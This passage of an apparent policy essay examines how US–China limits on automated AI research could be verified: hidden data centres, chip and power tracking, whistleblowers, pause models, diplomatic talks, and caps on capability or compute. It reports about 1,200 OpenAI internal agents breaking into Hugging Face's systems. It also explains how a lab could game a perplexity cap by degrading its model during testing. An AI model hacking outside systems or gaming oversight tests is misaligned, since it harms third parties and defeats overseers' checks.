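The company could make a promise that depends less on what its models are used for. One claim Amodo would like to make verifiable is that a company's internal AI research uses a specific model that has passed agreed tests. The company could go further and promise to run its best unreleased model on no more than 10,000 chips in one hall, and to run only approved older models everywhere else.

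No customer can use an unreleased model, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a request came from a customer or a research team. They could count the chips in the hall running that model, and re-run samples from the other halls to check that an approved model had produced the answers.

The rule would be cruder than a limit on research agents, because safety tests of the new model would count towards its limit while research with older models wouldn't. It also wouldn't solve the problem of unrecorded work. Scher compares restrictions that let chips run only approved models to the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. The company would have to add each new model to the approved list when releasing it to customers, and its researchers could then run it on all 100,000 chips.

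## Could a secret research programme be detected?

All these checks work only in data centres that inspectors know about. A government could obey a limit on automated research in its declared laboratories and break it elsewhere. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. Such centres could run both the models that generate new methods and the experiments that test them.

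How easily a rival could find such a covert project depends largely on how many chips it needs.

### How many chips does a new idea need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pre-training, the first main stage of training a language model. Meta and DeepSeek had used these innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models on which those two were based. For each innovation, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the training runs reported in the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the chips used.

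The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was in the half that needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and didn't require a full training run to test. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

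These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that the ideas also worked in larger models, so the real totals were higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise. The requirements are also growing, and if the trend continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

An algorithmic improvement that researchers can discover on eight chips may bring little benefit at that scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the main innovations in small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

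Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as models grow, chiefly the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. A covert team with eight chips could have invented the transformer, but it would have needed far more hardware to get most of the benefit, and larger training runs are easier to notice.

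This evidence has limits too. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their results for large models are extrapolations. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods that favour scale because they kept scaling up. A team permanently short of chips might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

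### When the researchers are copies of a model

A covert project today also needs experts, and the best ones are few and well known. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a government would struggle to recruit them for secret work without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb.

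Once AI can do the research by itself, a secret programme needs only chips and a capable model. A state could copy the model from one of its own declared laboratories. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

Suppose a covert site has 100 chips and uses half for agents and half for experiments. The agents could do the work of about 17,000 human researchers, on the same assumptions as for the 2,000 unexplained chips at the declared site. But the other 50 chips could run only six eight-chip experiments at a time, so each experiment would be shared by the equivalent of nearly 3,000 researchers. Most of their work would be wasted if progress depends on experiments, but if it depends mainly on thinking, a site the size of a shipping container could matter a great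 deal. As with the intelligence explosion, nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

### Finding the site

Satellites can usually find sites with more than about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because of the sites' cooling equipment, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A building for that many chips might cover only 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state actively hides it.

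Satellite images can show that a large data centre exists, but not whether it is used for research. Under an agreement that requires states to declare every large site, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it runs. Without such an agreement, a rival that finds the site learns only that there is another data centre.

Electricity records can expose much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as about 20 American households. Such a load stands out if it has its own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. In the early 2010s, the Canadian utility BC Hydro traced cannabis growers' electricity theft by comparing the power it sent into parts of its network with the power its meters recorded. Parshall estimates that about 4,000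 sites were stealing electricity at the peak, each drawing about as much as 16 H100s. The utility cut the theft by over 80%.

Chips are harder to find when they draw power through the meter of a factory or another large electricity user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips this way. A secret training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need about 130 of these sites, so inspectors making fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A research project might need only one site, and the same chance of finding it would require about 112,000 inspections a year, nearly four times as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

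Parshall assumes the investigators can trust the electricity data. This is reasonable for a government looking for a private offender at home, but a state hiding its own programme could falsify the records. It could also generate its own power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

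Sales records limit how many chips could be missing, but they don't show where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. According to the paper, further work would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. Estimates for a single country can be very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones far more easily than those already sold.

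Supporters of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, are more optimistic. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. The remaining 1% would still be about 200,000 chips.

### Finding out what it does

To learn what the chips are doing, an intelligence agency would have to intercept communications or find someone who knows. Scher suggests monitoring high-risk organisations' communications, tracking payments for hiring or chip rental, and reading the scientific literature, as nuclear inspectors do. But interception works best when people in different places have to talk to each other, and AI research agents in one building can share results without sending anything outside.

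*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but human sources more important, because disinformation will become common and electronic communications may become less secure. A human source could also explain a project's goals.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

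Automation would leave fewer people who could report a secret programme. If each insider had a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a report within a year would be almost certain with 300 insiders, but the chance would be only 18% with 10. Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain the chips at 130 sites, although electricians and the staff of the host buildings might also notice something. These people might know about the chips without knowing what the agents were working on.

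Interviews would face the same problem. Inspectors could ask leading researchers what they had been working on, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Scher would also support research into lie detection, although polygraphs haven't proved reliable for screening. Good interviews could expose a scientist's secret job, but a fully automated project might not employ any scientists.

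A search of the site could produce better evidence, including code, plans and records of experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. No state has ever used this right. For AI, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge, which might stop a friendly local official from warning the suspects. But inspectors have to know where to go, and staff at a small site could erase its records quickly.

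### Two programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also did legitimate medical research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

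During the 1980s, Iraq hid part of its nuclear weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a complex near Baghdad that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors were already visiting. The inspectors checked declared nuclear material while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere in the complex. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, helped by information from a defector, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to admit them to undeclared sites.

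In both cases, people who knew about the work revealed what outside observers had missed. Each programme employed thousands of people, any of whom might have talked, yet both remained largely hidden for years. A covert AI project with ten technicians could be much harder to expose.

### The clock on a pause

How quickly a rival must find a covert project depends on how fast the project could catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop improving their most capable AI models. Both keep buying chips, so their compute doubles every six months. If the follower began secret research at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it began a year into the pause, it would take only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

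The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time, which Gan calls the response window. Better monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but at a cost. In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets 1, because the race resumes. If inspectors would find a cheater at an average rate of $m$ times a month and the window is $w$ months, the cheater escapes with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

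$$3.2e^{-mw} + 1\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

This requires $mw$ to be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs each of them $27m$, so neither will accept an $m$ above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the critical window of about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. In the example, the window falls below this length after almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

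Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. The level of detection that deters cheating is also low enough that, at the start of the pause, a cheater would still have a 68% chance of success. A cautious government might want to reduce that to 10%, which would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

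Gan assumes that the cheater secretly runs its normal research programme, but a covert project would probably have far less compute. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country that hid 1% of its research compute would do its own research at a tenth of the usual speed. By Gan's simpler formula, which ignores acceleration, it would catch up in about 28 months instead of 12. The time only a little more than doubles because the country also learns from the leader's existing work, which the model assumes takes no compute. That assumption probably makes the estimate too short for a small covert project.

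The share of a country's compute that a secret project would need also shrinks as total compute grows. If the total doubles every six months, chips that made up 1% of it at the start make up only about 0.06% after two years. Inspectors would therefore have to account for an ever larger share of the total to rule out the same project.

If two countries are equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement between them can hold only if the cheater needs a substantial lead before it can do harm. The table shows Gan's results for two countries that have equal models and equal compute, with the lead measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause.

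| Lead that would be decisive | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | How long an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.3 months | Not at all |
| 9 months | 9 months | 5.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7.0 months | 12.4 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 11.2 months | 22.8 months |

If China caught up with the United States in both models and chips, each side would have less time to respond to cheating, so a pause would need better or cheaper monitoring than it would today. However, negotiators might find it easier to agree on equal terms.

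### Would the warning come early enough?

Some of the conditions that make detection possible may also disappear before states reach any agreement. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett of MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Governments could reverse some, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, but others would be almost impossible to undo, including the discovery of more efficient algorithms and the creation of a model that can automate AI research. A company that trained such a model couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it.

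Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous research programme needs 10,000 chips today, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. It would need only 100 chips, enough to fill a container, after just over four years at the slower rate, or little more than a year at the faster one. But if efficiency gains at that scale are as small as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same drop could take more than a decade. Barnett concludes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends that governments start tracking chips now.

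A large covert project might take long enough for rivals to discover it. One percent of China's estimated compute would be about 28,000 H100s, which a determined state might be able to hide. If such a project needed about 28 months to catch up, its rivals would have two years to notice missing chips or unusual power use, or to hear from a worried employee, though Biopreparat took much longer to expose. Without a pause, there could be even less time, since a rival might need its first reliable report about seven months after the leader began fully automated research.

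A site with 100 chips would probably go undetected. An agreement could still work only if such a small project was too slow to matter, which depends on how much research needs large experiments. The best time to set up chip records and whistleblower protections is therefore before research is fully automated, while a secret project still needs many chips and hundreds of people who might talk.

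## What have the United States and China agreed, and what else is proposed?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They hadn't agreed to limit AI research or to let anyone inspect a laboratory. Neither government mentioned automated AI research or companies' internal use of their models when it announced the agreement in September, and China didn't mention them in its account of the leaders' November meeting.

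### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and did not hold another before 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the long gap remarkable given how fast AI is developing and the growing number of incidents. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

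China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The visit nevertheless produced an agreement on AI, the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

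The White House, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words, but promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November. The White House also called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about machines smarter than people.

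Before the visit, each side had treated calls for restraint as a trick by the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for regulating frontier development and said this would need cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. A government that thinks this way will also suspect a rival's offer to slow down together, unless the offer comes with something it can check.

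### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in command of AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that none of this involved a commitment to slow AI development. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that on the same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described technical-level talks that had produced nothing to announce.

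An exchange about testing models "before their release" wouldn't necessarily cover a model that a company never releases. It also wouldn't cover the weeks or months when staff use a new model for research before the tests are finished.

In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". But he told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

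The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control only in general terms, so the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement. Even if China confirms the agreement, it would not stop a laboratory from handing all its research to AI.

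BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described one. The phrase may refer to the understanding on military decisions, and reading it as a limit on research would be unwise.

It is also unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due on 17 November. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised round, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

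### A warning in the Party's journal

In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

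One reading is that senior people in the Party have started to take the danger seriously. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, who read it to learn what the leadership thinks, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to frighten Americans. A less generous reading is that the warning serves China's interests. China wants a larger role in writing international rules for AI, the essay's subject, and the case for such rules is stronger if AI seems more dangerous. China is also months behind the United States and would benefit if the Americans became nervous and slowed down.

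The essay alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because China gave up almost nothing by publishing it. A domestic Chinese rule on automated research, or an offer to let foreigners check a Chinese laboratory, would be better evidence. Both readings could also be true, since officials can believe a danger is real and still hope their rival will make most of the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

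The essay should still change how American companies think about what they disclose. Officials who had never worried about an intelligence explosion can now read about the danger in Qiushi, so keeping figures on American progress secret does less to keep them calm. Proof that people still direct the research would be worth more to them.

### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the only new arrangement that might let either government learn something about the other's laboratories. Bessent wants each government to use it to warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models. But EconoTimes found that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

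The definition of a serious incident matters even more. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Chinese companies publish their models. Washington could have warned Beijing that the attack was an accident before anyone there suspected the American government. The public wording does not make clear whether Washington would have had to do so.

The channel would probably not cover METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, because nothing had gone wrong. But a rival government would find that news far more important than most accidents. The two governments could widen the channel to include such news. For example, they could agree to give notice when a company first uses more than a certain amount of compute for research agents, much as the Helsinki signatories announced large manoeuvres.

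Such a notice needs no inspectors and reveals no research methods. It proves very little, since the sender chooses the numbers. But a spy or whistleblower could later expose a false notice, and the other side would then have little reason to believe further ones. A true notice could come early, when the leader's advantage has hardly grown and both sides still have time to talk.

Before the US government could send China a useful notice through the channel, it would need a federal rule requiring companies to report the information. In the United States the companies hold the data, and the quarterly risk summaries they send to California and New York don't cover the speed of research.

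### Tools and thresholds

The July letter, in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington for help with pacing automated research, comes closer to addressing the problem. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown now, and a rival would learn nothing directly from the existence of pacing tools. But any tool that can slow research to a chosen speed also has to measure that speed, and a foreign government lacks that measurement.

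The thresholds that the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends would define when pacing starts, for instance when agents use 20% of a company's experimental compute. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to shift some people and chips to less risky work. It would have less reason to resist this than a shutdown, because it would keep all its people and chips.

A rival that knew the thresholds could tell in advance what would make American companies change course. It would also need to see where the companies' people and chips went to know whether they had done so. For example, a rival that heard only about OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August would have overestimated their effect, because most of the freed chips went to other models.

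IFP's plan also includes joint guidelines. If Washington and Beijing adopted them, each would have to measure its companies in the same way, so their figures would be comparable. That could be useful even if neither side fully trusted the other's figures, because a sudden change is easier to notice in a familiar measure than in one a company has just invented. But guidelines carry no penalty, and Chinese officials would probably judge these in light of IFP's support for tighter chip controls.

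### Limiting what models can do

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would apply to the models, not to their use. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

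Under a cap on ability, an inspector doesn't have to determine why someone ran a model, which is the hardest question to answer. The inspector can treat a tutoring company's request and a training team's request alike. If no model is good enough to do research without people, no team can hand its research over entirely, whatever it calls its project.

For the measuring stick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

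$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gave every correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. The test takes little compute and produces a single number, so a company could share its result without revealing how it trained the model. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly with more training, which would help both sides see a limit approaching.

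Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, even when everybody is honest, because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each needing 800 bits to encode it. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their perplexities are about 9 and 16. An agreement would have to use bits per character instead, which is 0.8 for both models. The parties would also need test passages in both English and Chinese that neither side's models had seen.

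Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious for a rival worried about automated research. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as getting an experiment to run without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit would therefore have a strong reason to move its compute to reinforcement learning, which could make its models far better researchers without changing their measured perplexity.

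A company could also game the test easily. If it mixed its model's predictions half and half with random guesses, the probability of each correct token would fall by about half and the perplexity would double. The company could then undo the change after the test. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company ran every day, which would require much of the same work as verifying a data centre. They would also have to find every internal model, including any the company had not disclosed.

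A broader set of tests would be harder to game than perplexity, but a cap on ability would not limit how many copies of a model a company can run. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, so a cap set at today's level would leave companies free to run many more research agents and to make them cheaper. The cap would rule out fully autonomous research only if it took effect before models could do such research.

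### Limiting compute instead

A cap on total compute also avoids questions about purpose, and inspectors can check it with simpler methods, mainly by counting chips. But it can also restrict uses that the promise allows. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips, the company promised to use no more than 10,000 for research agents. If inspectors can't distinguish research agents' use from customers' use at all, the cap would have to be 10,000 chips for the entire site to guarantee that the company keeps its promise. The company would have to switch off 90,000 chips, including most of the 30,000 that serve customers.

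With a cap of 100,000, the customers keep their service, but the company could use every chip for research. Without a check on what the chips are used for, a compute cap therefore either blocks a lot of harmless use or allows up to ten times as many research agents as the promise did. Even roughly accurate knowledge of how the chips are used makes a better compromise possible.

The cap would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, then after two years 100,000 chips could do what takes 900,000 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and negotiate each reduction with companies that had just invested in the chips.

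### Slowing down or stopping

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together and verify that both are doing so. The plan relies on states declaring the large data centres that hold about 99% of the relevant compute. Each country would learn where nearly all of the other's compute is and get some access to check its use, which is far more than it would learn from an alert or a test score. The declared locations would also be roughly the list of targets that a state planning sabotage would want.

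A slowdown is harder to verify than a halt. If all large training runs are banned, a single one is proof of cheating. If some progress is allowed, inspectors have to tell whether a laboratory is moving at, say, the agreed half speed or at three-quarters speed. Even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic, could only estimate the company's speed-up from AI at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But a slowdown requires both sides to give up less, so they may be more willing to start one.

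Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to place them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models.

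At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, while a site with 100,000 of them would take seven hours. An owner with fewer than 16 chips therefore can't do much forbidden training in a useful amount of time, so inspectors can concentrate on larger groups of chips.

But a limit on training doesn't stop anyone from using existing models to do AI research, and those models might find methods that achieve more with less compute. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This means inspectors still have to judge the purpose of research, with help from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would have been sufficient if states had adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will was missing.

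The table puts the options in order, from a simple warning to a joint halt. The last column assumes that the United States starts eight months ahead.

| Option | What a rival would learn | Evidence it would need | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts, agreed in September | That something has gone wrong, if the sender reports it | The sender's word | None |
| Exchange of testing methods, planned | How the other side tests its models | Documents and meetings | Little |
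| Notice of a large increase in research agents | Roughly when automation is expanding | Company figures, with later checks if possible | None |
| IFP's thresholds | When a company should change course, and whether it did | Records of staff and compute, ideally audited | Shrinks if only American companies comply |
| OpenAI's cap on ability | How capable the best declared model is | Tests of all internal models, and proof that they are the ones in use | Shrinks while the leader waits at the cap |
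| Plan A's slowdown | Where nearly all compute is, and how fast each side is moving | Inspections, chip records and a search for hidden sites | Lasts longer if both slow equally |
| The draft treaty's halt | Where nearly all chips are, and that no large training is under way | All of the above, plus monitoring of researchers | Stays the same unless someone cheats |

The evidence required increases most after IFP's thresholds. Up to that point, a government can act alone and choose what to publish. From the cap on ability onwards, each side has to know something about the other's hidden models or chips, and nobody has yet built a complete system for finding this out.

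### Who would lose from a limit?

The most common objection is that a limit would delay the benefits of AI. A two-year halt might postpone a new treatment by as much as two years, and patients could die waiting for it. The delay depends on the type of limit. A cap on ability delays nothing until a model reaches it. IFP's plan might bring some benefits forward, because hospitals and businesses are still learning to use existing models. A tight cap on total compute would sacrifice the most benefits, because it would take chips away from customers as well as researchers.

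Limits can also reward whoever takes them least seriously. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones kept their pace, a lead of eight months would shrink to two. Within one country, a careful company that holds back may likewise lose customers to a careless one. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone for long. It is a weaker argument against a joint limit, where the danger is undetected cheating, and it does not apply to alerts or shared measures.

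The American government's wish to stay ahead may be the biggest obstacle. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

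Yet some limits would protect that lead. If both countries slowed to half speed, China would need sixteen months to close a gap that would take eight at today's pace. Washington ought to like this arrangement, but Beijing would have good reason to refuse it as a way of keeping China in second place. A fixed cap on ability would instead erase the lead, because the leader would reach the cap first and wait there until China caught up about eight months later.

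A negotiator could combine the two by having both sides first slow down equally, which would preserve the American lead while they tested inspections, and then stop at a common cap, where China could catch up. China would have to open its laboratories to inspectors well before it gained equality. The United States would give up its lead in exchange for knowing what Chinese laboratories were doing. Bessent's remarks in November suggest that Washington isn't ready to make that trade.
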